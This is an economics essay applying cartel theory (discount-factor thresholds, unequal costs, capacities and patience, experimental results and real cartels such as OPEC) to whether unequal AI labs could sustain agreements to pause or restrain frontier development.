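The wait most slows the lab that gets the most research help from its own models, which will usually be the leader. If that help was why the leader was pulling away, a long enough wait could stop the gap from widening, and a laggard that wanted a freeze might then no longer need one. The rule would barely slow a lab whose researchers get little help from AI. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about sceptics, who could accept the rule because, if they are right about AI, it would change little.

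A wait would also give labs a reason to sell a new model to the public before their own researchers could use it, as the AI Futures Project notes. If the rule covered only a lab's use of its own models, a lagging lab could buy access to the leader's newest model and use it for research the same day, unless the leader refused to sell to it or forbade that use in its terms of sale.

Even a rule that covers every model, whoever built it, could help the laggard. If the rule imposes a 9-month wait, the leader's researchers have to use the leader's model from 9 months ago. If the leader sold that model to the public, the laggard's researchers can use it too. Both labs then do their research with the same model, even though the leader is 6 months ahead. The leader could prevent this only by keeping its models from its competitors, which would lose it some revenue.

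### Safety floors and rivals' costs

Many of the costs of a safety floor are fixed, so they weigh more on a small lab. If a floor cost $50 million a year, it would take up a tenth of the revenue of a lab earning $500 million but a thousandth of the revenue of a lab earning $50 billion.

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm supports a cost that falls on everybody because it hurts competitors more. Many accusations of regulatory capture are based on this idea. The strategy is profitable only if the big firm gains more from its rival's weakness than it pays in added costs, and the example gives a way to check this.

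Suppose the two labs together earn 100 a year and each spends half its opening revenue on research, 38.5 for the leader and 11.5 for the laggard. The floor costs each lab 1 a year, taken from research, which cuts the leader's research budget by under 3 per cent and the laggard's by nearly 9. Under the square-root rule, the leader's speed drops from 1 to 0.99 months of progress a month and the laggard's from 1.25 to 1.19, so the gap closes by 0.21 months each month instead of 0.25. Over 24 months the leader's average share rises from 64.2 to 66.6 per cent. The leader pays 1 a year and takes in 2.4 more, so it would want this rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

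At the lower sensitivity of 0.075, raising rivals' costs fails. The labs start with 61 and 39 per cent of the revenue, so the cost burdens the laggard less, and a given gap in model quality earns the leader less. The leader pays 1 and gains about 0.4. The strategy works best for a leader whose rival is much smaller and whose customers switch readily to the better model. A leader that pays a cost it cannot expect to recover may simply think that the floor is a good idea.

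Legislators can exempt small labs by regulating only frontier developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from Anthropic that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, among other duties. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such revenue thresholds really spare them the burden. A lagging lab just above the threshold would still have to meet all the requirements.

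Exempting laggards matters much more if the rule slows research than if it only requires reports. Suppose the half-speed rule applies only to the leader until the laggard catches up, and then to both. The gap shrinks by 0.75 months each month and disappears after 8 months. If the labs then stay level, the leader averages 55 per cent, the same as under the cap. This leader prefers half speed for everyone to racing, but much prefers racing to half speed for the frontier alone.

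Some safety minimums burden the leader more because they require it to share its work. The AI Futures Project wants labs to publish the results of the research they do to meet the safety minimum, along with most of the code. A lab that used the computing power set aside for this research to improve its own models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Laggards would gain whenever the published work was useful for building better models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes every finding about capability and no lab can get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so a leader would keep some of its advantage.

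Requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety may not slow any of them. In the same paper, racing labs that must put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety raise the share for research from 50 to 75 per cent and leave nothing for customers. The paper assumes that labs earn nothing from customers during the race, which exaggerates the effect. But a lab with large cash reserves could still shift some computing power from customers to research, while a laggard that depends on sales could not.

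### Whom each restraint favours

| Restraint | Whom it favours | What would reverse that |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The leader, if the laggard is catching up | The leader is pulling away, or the laggard buys more chips during the freeze |
| Speed limit that slows everything in proportion | The leader, if the laggard is catching up | The leader is pulling away, or the limit leaves copying alone |
| The same maximum rate of progress for every lab | The leader, if the laggard is catching up | The leader is pulling away |
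| Fixed cap on capability | The laggard | The laggard expects to overtake and stay ahead; a very high cap affects neither lab |
| Cap that lifts when a lab meets a safety standard | The leader, slightly, if both need the same time to meet it | The laggard can reuse the leader's safety methods |
| Fixed ceiling on computing power | The lab with fewer chips | The lab with more chips also gets more out of each one |
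| Limit on the percentage of chips used for research | The lab with more chips, which stays faster | The lab with fewer chips has the better model and would lose its lead in a full-speed race |
| Waiting period before a new model can help with research | The lab whose research depends less on its own new models, usually the laggard | The laggard relies on AI for research as much as the leader and cannot buy the leader's models |
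| Safety floor with fixed costs | The leader, if it is much larger | Customers care little about a lead, or costs rise with revenue |
| Safety floor for frontier labs only | Labs below the threshold | The laggard is just above the threshold |
| Duty to publish research | The laggard | Labs publish late or leave out what matters |

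## Testing an agreement for unequal costs and capacities

A lab that gains from an agreement may gain even more by signing it and then cheating. Two identical firms can sustain an agreement despite this incentive if their discount factor is at least 0.5, but labs are not identical. When firms differ in costs, capacity or patience, cartel theorists calculate a separate threshold for each firm, and the agreement holds only if every firm is patient enough to meet its own.

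### When one firm has lower costs

Suppose customers buy 100 units in every period at any price up to 1. One firm can make a unit at no cost, while the other pays 0.4. If they compete, the low-cost firm charges just under 0.4, sells all 100 units and earns almost 40. The high-cost firm earns nothing.

Now suppose they agree to charge 1 and share the customers equally. The low-cost firm earns 50 a period and the high-cost firm earns 30. If the low-cost firm undercuts the agreed price, it earns 100 once. The high-cost firm then goes back to competing, but the low-cost firm still earns 40 a period. It therefore keeps its word if

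50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 40δ / (1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.83.

The high-cost firm would earn 60 once by cheating and nothing afterwards, so its threshold is still 0.5.

The firms can lower the 0.83 threshold by giving the low-cost firm a larger share, s, of the customers. The low-cost firm keeps its word if 100s ≥ 100 − 60δ, which is the earlier condition with 100s in place of 50. The high-cost firm gets the remaining customers and keeps its word only if s ≤ δ. The largest share it will accept for the low-cost firm is therefore s = δ, which makes the low-cost firm's condition 160δ ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 0.625. At that threshold, the low-cost firm serves 62.5 per cent of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues give the general formula for the threshold as 1 / (2 − d), where d is the cost difference divided by the low-cost firm's profit per unit at the agreed price, which is 0.4 here.

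A large cost difference can also stop a firm from joining. If the high-cost firm paid 0.6 a unit, the low-cost firm would earn 60 from competing, so it would turn down an equal split that gave it 50, however patient it was.

A better product has the same effect as a lower cost, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. Suppose each unit costs both firms 0.4, and customers will pay 1 for one firm's product and 1.4 for the other's. In a price war, the firm with the better product can charge just under 0.8 and still win every customer. It makes a profit of about 0.4 on each of 100 units, so the threshold is again 0.625. A lab with the best model is probably in a similar position, because many customers would stay with it through a price war.

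If labs agree to limit research rather than prices, the relevant cost is what each lab pays for a month of progress. The lab that pays least can gain the most ground by secretly restarting work and has the least to fear from a renewed race. That lab is not necessarily the leader. If both labs spend the same, and a laggard makes 1.25 months of progress by copying while the leader makes one, the laggard pays 20 per cent less per month of progress. Under Gan's square-root rule, a lab with four times its rival's chips also uses twice as many chips per month of progress. So a laggard could be harder to hold to a freeze than the leader. But an advantage from copying would be temporary, whereas the cartel formula treats the cost difference as permanent.

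The formula also leaves out what a lab keeps after cheating. A firm that cuts its price stops gaining as soon as the others cut theirs, but a lab that secretly trains a better model still has the model when its rivals find out. Take two identical labs that share 100 a period equally, and suppose that cheating once gives a lab a lead worth P in every later period. The threshold discount factor is then 50 / (100 − P), which is 0.625 if P is 20 and 0.83 if P is 40. If P is 50 or more, neither lab will keep its word at any discount factor. Changing the shares doesn't help, because giving one lab more makes the other more tempted to cheat.

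### Harsher punishments and payments between rivals

The threshold of 0.625 assumes that the firms go back to ordinary competition after one of them cheats. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) shows that the high-cost firm can credibly threaten something worse. After the low-cost firm cheats, both firms charge 0, and all the customers buy from the low-cost firm, which makes no profit. If it raised its price, the customers would move to its rival. The high-cost firm sells nothing at 0 and would sell nothing at a higher price, so it has no reason to stop. A low-cost firm with half the market now chooses between 50 a period and 100 once, so its threshold falls back to 0.5.

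This is risky for the high-cost firm, which offers to sell for 0 something that costs it 0.4 to make. If the low-cost firm raised its price even slightly, the high-cost firm would have to serve everybody at a loss of 40. Miklós-Thal acknowledges that economists commonly dismiss such behaviour as implausible, but she replies that three or more firms can take turns holding the price down. Two firms can limit the very low price to an initial period and then return to the agreement, as long as they are patient enough to sustain some collusion.

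Miklós-Thal also considers side payments, which are transfers of money between cartel members. The low-cost firm can then make all 100 units and pay the other firm to stay out. This saves the 20 that the high-cost firm would have spent making half of them. If ordinary competition follows cheating, the low-cost firm must keep at least 100 − 60δ of the profit, and the high-cost firm must receive at least 60 − 60δ. A profit of 100 covers both amounts only if δ is at least 0.5. With the harsher punishment, the low-cost firm needs only 100 − 100δ, and the threshold falls to 0.375.

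| What follows cheating | Threshold without side payments | Threshold with side payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition, in which the low-cost firm still earns 40 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| The harshest credible punishment, in which it earns nothing | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A cost difference can make an agreement easier to keep than it would be for identical firms, as long as the firms can punish violations severely and pay each other.

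Labs have rough equivalents of these tools. A laggard could punish a leader by giving its own model away, but it can't easily set a price below zero. Suppose that serving a customer costs either lab 0.1 and that customers value the leader's model 0.4 more than the laggard's. If the laggard's model is free, the leader can still charge just under 0.4 and earn about 0.3 per customer. It would earn 0.4 in an ordinary price war, so the harsher punishment reduces that profit by only a quarter.

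A leader could pay a laggard with cheap access to chips, a licence for its best model or a share of revenue. Antitrust law typically prohibits payments like these. Miklós-Thal notes that members of the lysine cartel disguised their payments as purchases from one another. Amodei's proposed exemption for cooperation on safety might not cover payments between labs.

### When one firm has more capacity

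*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) studies firms with the same costs but different capacities. Suppose customers again buy 100 units at any price up to 1, units cost nothing to make, and three firms can make 150 units between them.

If each firm can make 50, each sells 33.3 under an equal agreement and leaves the rest of its capacity idle. A firm that undercuts the others sells 50 once. The other two can then serve all 100 customers, so they can push the price to 0 and leave the cheat with nothing. Each firm keeps to the agreement if 33.3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50, or δ ≥ 0.33. This is lower than the 0.67 that three identical firms need without capacity limits, because here a cheat can't take all the customers.

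Now suppose that one firm can make 90 and the others 30 each, and that they agree to sell 60, 20 and 20, in proportion to capacity. If the large firm cheats, it sells 90 once. Its rivals can serve only 60 customers between them, so the other 40 have to buy from the large firm even if it charges 1. The large firm can therefore count on 40 a period throughout a price war, and it keeps its word if

60 / (1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 40δ / (1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.6.

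The small firms have the same threshold. The large firm would never sell its 90 units for less than 0.44 each, because that would bring in less than the 40 it can always get. A small firm can therefore sell its 30 units just below 0.44 and earn about 13.3 a period in a price war. If it cheats, it earns 30 once and 13.3 a period from then on, compared with 20 a period if it keeps to the agreement, so its threshold is also 0.6. Other quotas would make the agreement harder to sustain. If the large firm sold 65, for example, its threshold would fall to 0.5, but the small firms would sell 17.5 each and their threshold would rise to 0.75.

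In cases like this, the threshold depends on whether the small firms together can serve the whole market. If they can't, it is the large firm's capacity divided by total capacity, here 90/150. If they can, it is 1 minus the ratio of demand to total capacity, which is 1 − 100/150 for the three equal firms. Both formulas count each firm's capacity only up to the size of the market.

Unequal capacities can even help sustain an agreement, but Compte and colleagues find that this happens only when there are at least three firms and total capacity is more than twice demand. Three firms that can each make 100 units need a discount factor of at least 0.67. If one can make 200 and the others 50 each, they need only 0.5. The two small firms can still meet all demand, so they can punish the large firm fully, but each small firm now gains less from cheating. The large firm has no use for its extra 100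 units.

Their results depend on each firm keeping a constant share of the market, even during a price war. Miklós-Thal reports that other economists have since designed harsher punishments for firms with limited capacity, so 0.6 may be too high. Without assuming constant shares, Compte and colleagues still show that inequality makes collusion harder when capacity is tight. If three equal firms are only just patient enough to collude, an equally patient group with the same total capacity can't sustain full collusion when its smallest member has less than two thirds of the capacity of its largest.

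A takeover by the largest firm makes an agreement harder to keep, even though it leaves fewer firms to agree. If the firm with a capacity of 90 buys one of the small firms, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.77. If the two small firms merge, the threshold stays at 0.6. Moving 10 units of capacity from the large firm to each small one lowers it to 0.47.

Compte and colleagues apply this reasoning to Nestlé's takeover of Perrier in 1992. By their estimates, Perrier could have bottled more than twice as much water as the whole French market bought, while Nestlé and its rival BSN could each supply about a third of the market. The formula gives a threshold of 0.59 before the takeover and 0.74 afterwards if Nestlé had kept everything. The European Commission required Nestlé to sell brands and capacity to a third company, which may have made collusion easier by giving the smaller firms more power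 to punish cheating. The Commission wanted to avoid that effect, but someone drafting a restraint on AI labs would want it.

### Computing power as capacity

Computing power is the closest thing labs have to capacity. A lab with most of the chips has less to fear from a price war, because its rivals can't serve all its customers. ChinaTalk estimates that the top American labs have 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs. If the two groups were two firms in one market that neither could serve alone, the threshold would be 16/17, or about 0.94, which is a demanding check.

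That figure depends on conditions that may not hold. Customers must be willing to switch to the smaller group's models, and the two groups must sell in the same market. The labs together must also have more computing power than their customers want. Without that spare capacity, every lab can sell all its computing power at the highest price customers will pay, so a price war has no effect and laggards can't use one as punishment.

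The model also keeps capacities fixed, but labs can buy chips or move them between uses, so a pause in training could change the result. Suppose the labs with capacities of 90, 30 and 30 had been using half their chips for research, and the pause frees those chips to serve customers. Their capacities double to 180, 60 and 60. The small labs can now serve the whole market, and the threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.55. But if the leader cheats and the others respond by restarting their own research, the others lose that extra capacity and have to choose between competing for customers and trying to catch up.

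### Agreeing on a price and a split

Firms patient enough to keep an agreement may still fail to reach one. Suppose demand now falls as the price rises, so that customers buy 100 × (2 − price) units. The low-cost firm would make the most money at a price of 1, and the high-cost firm at 1.2.

Miklós-Thal shows that any agreement that makes the most of both firms' profits, without side payments, sets a price between the two firms' preferred prices. The low-cost firm then has an extra reason to cheat, because cheating also lets it return to its preferred price. In this example, with the harshest punishments, that raises the threshold only from 0.5 to about 0.504, at a price of roughly 1.12. Disagreement over the price may delay a deal here, but it hardly makes the deal less stable.

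Agreeing on how to split customers is a bigger problem. Two identical firms with a discount factor of 0.7 could sustain any split between 30/70 and 70/30, and half each is the obvious choice, or what economists call a focal point. In the first cost example, with ordinary competition as the punishment, the agreement holds only if the low-cost firm gets between 58 and 70 per cent of customers. That rules out an equal split, and no number in the range stands out.

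A cartel would earn the most in total by having its low-cost firm make everything, but less efficient firms might then earn less inside the cartel than outside it and, without side payments, refuse to join. Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita (2018), in *Imperfect collusion in an asymmetric duopoly*, trace this objection to Joe Bain, who raised it in 1948. They find that some weaker form of collusion is always sustainable, however unequal the costs, but that the least efficient firm limits how far the firms can collude. Their result assumes that firms choose quantities rather than prices, that their costs rise with output and that each gives the same weight to its rival's profit.

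In *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, Vasconcelos (2005) models firms with unequal holdings of an asset that affects their costs, and finds that a merger hinders collusion if it makes the holdings more unequal. Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita report that the least efficient firm is the main obstacle in that model too. In the capacity example, by contrast, the largest firm was hard to punish effectively. An analyst should therefore check whether the strongest and weakest labs would each be tempted to break the agreement.

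The way firms divide profits can reverse the effect of a cost difference. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, contrast two earlier results. Rothschild (1999) assumed that firms maximise their joint profit and found that cost differences do not support collusion. Collie (2004) found that they do when firms divide the market so that each is equally tempted to cheat. The sharing rule can't be the whole explanation, because the split that produced 0.625 also made both firms equally tempted and the threshold still rose. The kind of competition probably matters as well.

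In Guigou and de Lamirande's own model, managers' pay rises with their firm's profit and falls with the rival's. If neither manager's pay depends on the rival's profit, the threshold is 0.53. If both managers subtract a third of the rival's profit from their own, it rises to 0.57. If one subtracts two thirds and the other nothing, it is 0.56, so unequal weights make an agreement slightly easier to keep than equal ones. The managers of AI labs may also care about beating rivals for its own sake. If so, a pause would be harder to keep than one would estimate from profits alone.

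Quotas are harder to use among labs than in a cartel. A cartel can assign customers to its members, but labs that agree to a pause would have to shift revenue through the terms of the restraint, such as the choice between a freeze and a cap. Equal ceilings, equal delays and equal percentages of computing power could each seem like an even split, but they favour different labs. If the main benefit of a pause is a lower risk of disaster, the labs can't divide that benefit, because every lab gets all of it.

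Someone also has to pay for running the agreement. *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2012) finds that when a cartel has a fixed cost that its leader has to cover, collusion is easiest among moderately unequal firms. The leader must be large enough to bear the cost, and the others must get enough to stay. An inspection regime would have a similar fixed cost. If the leading lab paid for inspections, some inequality might make a pause easier to organise.

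### When one lab is more patient

Firms can also differ in patience. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) gives two likely reasons: some firms pay more to borrow, and some managers care more about the short term. A lab that depends on expensive outside funding may therefore be less patient than one that belongs to a rich parent company.

When two firms have equal costs, each keeps to the agreement only if its market share is at least 1 minus its discount factor. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, derives from this that some split will work as long as the two discount factors add up to at least 1. For example, firms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 can't share the market equally, because the impatient firm needs at least 70 per cent. But the patient firm needs only 10 per cent, so a split that gives it 25 per cent and the impatient firm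 75 per cent would hold.

Which split they would choose is less clear. By Andersson's account, Harrington (1989) found in *Collusion among asymmetric firms* that firms negotiate an equal split if both discount factors are above 0.5. Andersson thinks this result is an artefact of a bargaining formula in which the discount factors cancel out. In Andersson's model, the firms take turns making offers. The more patient firm has a stronger position because it can hold out for longer, but a very impatient rival would cheat unless it got a large share. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient firm gets 71 per cent if it makes the first offer and 64 per cent if its rival does. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, a patient firm that makes the first offer has to give its rival 70 per cent to keep it from cheating.

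Labs could also differ in patience because they disagree about the chance that the contest will still be open in a year. If their ordinary yearly discount factor is 0.9, a lab that puts the chance at 90 per cent has an effective factor of 0.81, and one that puts it at 50 per cent has 0.45. These add up to more than 1, so if cheating takes a year to come to light, an agreement can hold as long as the less patient lab gets between 55 and 81 per cent of the benefits. If both labs put the chance at 50 per cent, their effective factors add up to only 0.9, and no split of the benefits can sustain an agreement.

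The timing of the benefits also matters. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes an agreement in which the less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. A pause could copy this by giving the less patient lab its concessions early. Once it had received them, that lab would have less reason to stay, so the later terms would still have to pass the same test.

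### How quickly rivals must notice cheating

These thresholds are easier to use as deadlines, so the table gives the longest time rivals can take to notice cheating and respond if each agreement is to hold. One column is for a firm that pays 10 per cent interest a year. The other is for a lab that expects an early winner and has a yearly discount factor of 0.45.

| Agreement | Threshold | Longest delay at 10 per cent interest | Longest delay for a lab that expects an early winner |
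|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms with equal capacities of 50 | 0.33 | 11.5 years | 16 months |
| Two identical firms | 0.5 | 7.3 years | 10 months |
| Capacities of 90, 30 and 30 | 0.6 | 5.4 years | 7.7 months |
| Costs of 0 and 0.4, best split | 0.625 | 4.9 years | 7.1 months |
| Costs of 0 and 0.4, equal split | 0.83 | 1.9 years | 2.7 months |
| Two groups with computing power of 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 7.6 months | 4 weeks |

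These deadlines are generous for ordinary firms, even quite unequal ones, because a price cut rarely stays secret for two years. They are much tighter for labs that expect an early winner. Labs can keep their best models internal for months, which can be longer than the shortest deadlines. Rivals who waited for a public release would often respond too late, so an agreement between very unequal labs would need inspectors inside each lab.

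## What experiments and real cartels show about unequal firms

The thresholds in the previous section help to judge whether unequal firms could keep an agreement, but not whether people would reach one. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to run imaginary firms in a laboratory, and have studied cartels that courts and regulators uncovered. The results seem to conflict, because unequal firms in the laboratory usually fail to cooperate unless they can talk, while many real cartels had very unequal members.

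### Pairs that could not talk

In *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (Mason, Phillips and Nowell, 1992), 65 pairs of people ran competing firms for at least 35 periods. In each period, each person chose how much to produce, and the price fell as the pair produced more. Both firms had low costs in 19 pairs, both had high costs in 21, and the costs differed in 25. The unequal pairs cooperated less than the equal ones and took longer to settle into a pattern.

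Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, re-examined the data from the 19 low-cost pairs and the 25 unequal ones. The players could not negotiate because the members of a pair sat in different rooms, did not know who the other was, and saw only the other's choice on a slip of coloured paper.

The table compares Mason's estimates of the output the players settled on with the competitive output, which is what each firm would choose if it cared only about the current period and correctly guessed its rival's choice. The profits follow from the experiment's price, which was 4 minus a twenty-fourth of total output, and the high-cost firm's cost of 0.5 a unit.

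| Player | Competitive output | Actual output | Competitive profit | Profit at the actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm in an equal low-cost pair | 32 | 29.2 | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Low-cost firm in an unequal pair | 36 | 33.2 | 54 | 53.0 |
| High-cost firm in an unequal pair | 24 | 24.5 | 24 | 26.8 |

Low-cost players cut their output by about 2.8 units whether their partner's costs were low or high. High-cost partners, on average, did not cut theirs. In these unequal pairs, the low-cost players therefore earned slightly less than they would have by competing, while their partners earned 12 per cent more.

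The unequal pairs could have had a much better deal, but they didn't find it. If both firms had cut output by a fifth, the low-cost firm would have earned 57.6 and the high-cost firm 28.8. By the same kind of calculation as in the previous section, that deal needs a discount factor of at least 0.52, compared with 0.53 for an equal pair that shares the highest possible profit, so inequality hardly changed how patient the firms had to be. From period 35 on, the experiment had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each period, which works like a discount factor of 0.8, so both firms could have kept the deal.

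Mason blames the small sellers for the failure. He suggests that they may be less patient, or that people may dislike earning less than their partner, which would make a high-cost player reluctant to give anything up. However, his estimate for the high-cost players has a standard error of 4.3 units, so they may have cut their output a little.

Other experiments in which firms choose quantities had similar results. In *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024), fully informed pairs with equal costs partly cooperated, but any difference in costs brought output back to roughly the competitive level. In *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets* (1997), Mason and Phillips let some players know each other's profits. This helped equal pairs cooperate, but in unequal pairs it only raised the low-cost player's share and left total output unchanged.

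### Unequal capacities and rising costs

Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, tested the capacity model of Compte and colleagues with 60 people from across a university campus. The firms in each market could together make 402 units at no cost, and 300 simulated customers would each buy one unit at any price up to 100. Players set their own prices and could not discuss them, but after each period they saw every price and profit in their market. Fonseca and Normann ran six markets of each kind, each for at least 30 periods.

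| Capacities | Threshold discount factor | Average price if firms think only of the current period | Average price observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 |

Fonseca and Normann found that unequal capacities lowered the price by about 12, after controlling for the number of firms. The theory predicts the direction of this effect but does badly in other ways. Three equal firms have the lowest threshold, so they should have colluded most easily, yet pairs of firms charged more. After period 30 the game continued with a probability of five sixths, or 0.83. This is above all four thresholds, so every market could have sustained a price of 100, but none did so for long. Even firms with equal capacities all charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row.

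The players earned about £16 each for an hour. Managers with billions at stake might search harder for a deal, though they would also gain more by cheating on it.

Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, found that equal pairs of firms were no more likely to collude than unequal ones, and if anything the unequal pairs reached higher prices and profits. The pairs set prices repeatedly, and each firm's cost per unit rose as it produced more. In an earlier version, *Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), full information about profits raised prices in unequal pairs and made no difference in equal ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Mason and Phillips found.

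Rising costs probably explain some of this. A firm that undercuts its rival has to serve extra customers at rising cost, so a price cut may not be profitable even for one period. Many prices are then stable without any threat of punishment, and the two firms mostly have to settle on the same one. A lab deciding how much computing power to put into research is choosing something more like a quantity than a price, so the discouraging experiments are probably the better guide.

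### What talking changed

*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared players who could not communicate, players who could announce non-binding prices, and players who could chat online. In the unequal pairs, one firm could make 18 units cheaply and the other could make 6, and further units cost both firms the same. Competition would bring the price to 54 or 55, while both firms would earn the most at a common price of 102.

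Announcements were enough for two equal firms to agree on a high price. Announcements also raised prices between two unequal firms, but the players showed little sign of coordinating, and collusion remained rare with more than two firms. Chat led to high prices in every kind of market. Its advantage over announcements was largest when firms were unequal and when there were more of them.

Harrington and colleagues made the bargaining fairly easy, since the firms differed in only a few units and agreed on the best price. Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, studied a harder case, in which firms with different costs chose quantities and disagreed about the best joint plan. The firms competed when they couldn't communicate, but when they could, the high-cost firms gained at the expense of the low-cost firms.

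In a theoretical example from Harrington and colleagues, the weaker firm needs the larger market share to keep to an agreement. The firms punish cheating by leaving the cheater with no sales for one period, then return to the agreement. The firm with more low-cost capacity loses more profit in that period, so a smaller share is enough to keep it from cheating. It needs only 40.3 per cent of the market, while the other firm needs 50.4 per cent, so an equal split would fail. In the previous section's example, the low-cost firm needed the larger share because it could still earn a good profit in a price war.

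A lab that publicly says it would slow down if others did is making something like a price announcement. In these experiments, announcements worked only between two equal firms, whereas the US has at least four frontier labs of unequal strength. Detailed negotiation would be more promising but legally riskier.

### Why real cartels are often unequal

Research on real cartels gives a different picture. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion*, draw on studies of cartels that American authorities prosecuted, which Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006. In samples from throughout the twentieth century, the median cartel had between six and ten members, and some evidence suggests that cartels with many members lasted longer than those with few. Davies and Olczak (2008) studied cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006 and found a median of five members.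 The members' market shares were so unequal that Davies and Olczak doubted whether equal shares are common in real cartels.

Court records include only the cartels that were caught. Richard Posner suggested in 1970 that cartels of a few equal firms may be harder to detect, which would make them underrepresented in those records. Garrod and Olczak reply that studies of legal cartels, which had no reason to hide, still conflict with the usual theory.

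Data on legal cartels also suffer from selection bias, because researchers don't see the firms that tried to form a cartel and failed. Suppose 90 out of 100 industries have unequal firms, and that a cartel forms in 10 per cent of those but in 30 per cent of the equal ones. That gives nine unequal cartels and three equal ones, so three quarters of the cartels are unequal even though inequality makes a cartel only a third as likely. To test the theory, a researcher would need to know how many industries of each kind had the chance to form a cartel.

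Garrod and Olczak offer an explanation that fits both the laboratory results and the court records. In their model, firms can't see each other's prices or sales, and demand fluctuates. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival cheated or the market was weak, so firms that collude without talking sometimes start price wars by mistake. Cheating by the smallest firm is the hardest to spot. If a firm with 5 per cent of the market doubles its sales, it takes only about 5 per cent of its rivals' sales, compared with two thirds for a firm with 40 per cent of the market.

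The smaller the smallest firm, the more the others gain by meeting in secret and sharing their sales figures. Equal firms in a small market can often collude without meeting, while unequal firms need a cartel. On this account, the unequal cartels in the records are evidence that inequality makes cooperation harder and that good information can make up for this difficulty.

### Why small firms stay outside

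Many cartels leave some firms out. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites two studies that show this. In Hay and Kelly's study of American cases from 1963 to 1972, about two thirds of the 45 cartels with reported market shares did not include every firm. In Griffin's study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 did not.

Small firms gain less from joining because a firm outside the cartel can charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything it makes. Suppose again that 100 customers will each buy one unit at any price up to 1, and that units cost nothing to make. Four firms have capacities of 80, 50, 50 and 20, and their discount factor is 0.6. If all four join and share customers in proportion to capacity, each sells half of what it could make. The agreement can then hold, because it only requires a discount factor of at least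 0.5.

If the smallest firm leaves, it sells all 20 of its units instead of 10, doubling its profit. The other three firms share the remaining 80 customers, which raises their threshold to 0.56, and their cartel survives. If a firm with a capacity of 50 leaves instead, the remaining members have a combined capacity of 150 but only 50 customers. Their threshold rises to 0.67, the cartel collapses, and the firm that left earns nothing instead of 25. Only the smallest firm gains by leaving, because the cartel can survive without it.

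The participation condition compares joining an agreement with having no agreement. But a small firm can also stay out while the others keep the agreement, which is much better for it than having none.

*Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022) describes how the role of small firms varied across real cartels. Small firms joined the rubber chemicals cartel voluntarily, while large firms pressed them to join the citric acid cartel. Small firms preferred to stay out of the vitamins cartels, and the large firms in the industrial tubes cartel left them out because they posed little threat.

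Firms outside a cartel do not always stay small. Chinese suppliers were outside the vitamin B1 cartel, and Bos and Harrington report that the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 per cent in its first three years. If labs outside an AI pause could grow that quickly, an agreement that exempted them for being small would soon need revising.

### OPEC in 1982 and 1983

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel of governments that no court can hold to their promises. In the early 1980s, new oil, particularly from the North Sea, was pushing prices down, and OPEC responded with production quotas. Mason gives the figures, in millions of barrels a day, for OPEC's largest producer, Saudi Arabia, and two smaller ones.

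| Country | 1982 quota | 1982 output | 1983 quota | 1983 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.65 | 6.96 | 5.00 | Within quota |
| Iran | 1.20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Venezuela | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.85 |

In 1982 Iran produced twice its quota and Venezuela exceeded its own by 30 per cent, while Saudi Arabia produced 9 per cent less than it was entitled to. Iran and Venezuela together overproduced by 1.65 million barrels a day, and Saudi restraint offset about 0.7 million of that.

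OPEC then cut Saudi Arabia's quota by 2.65 million barrels a day, or 35 per cent, and raised Venezuela's by 12 per cent. It doubled Iran's to almost exactly what Iran had been producing in breach of the old one, which was largely why compliance improved in 1983. A member that expects its quota to be raised to match its output has a reason to overproduce before the next negotiation.

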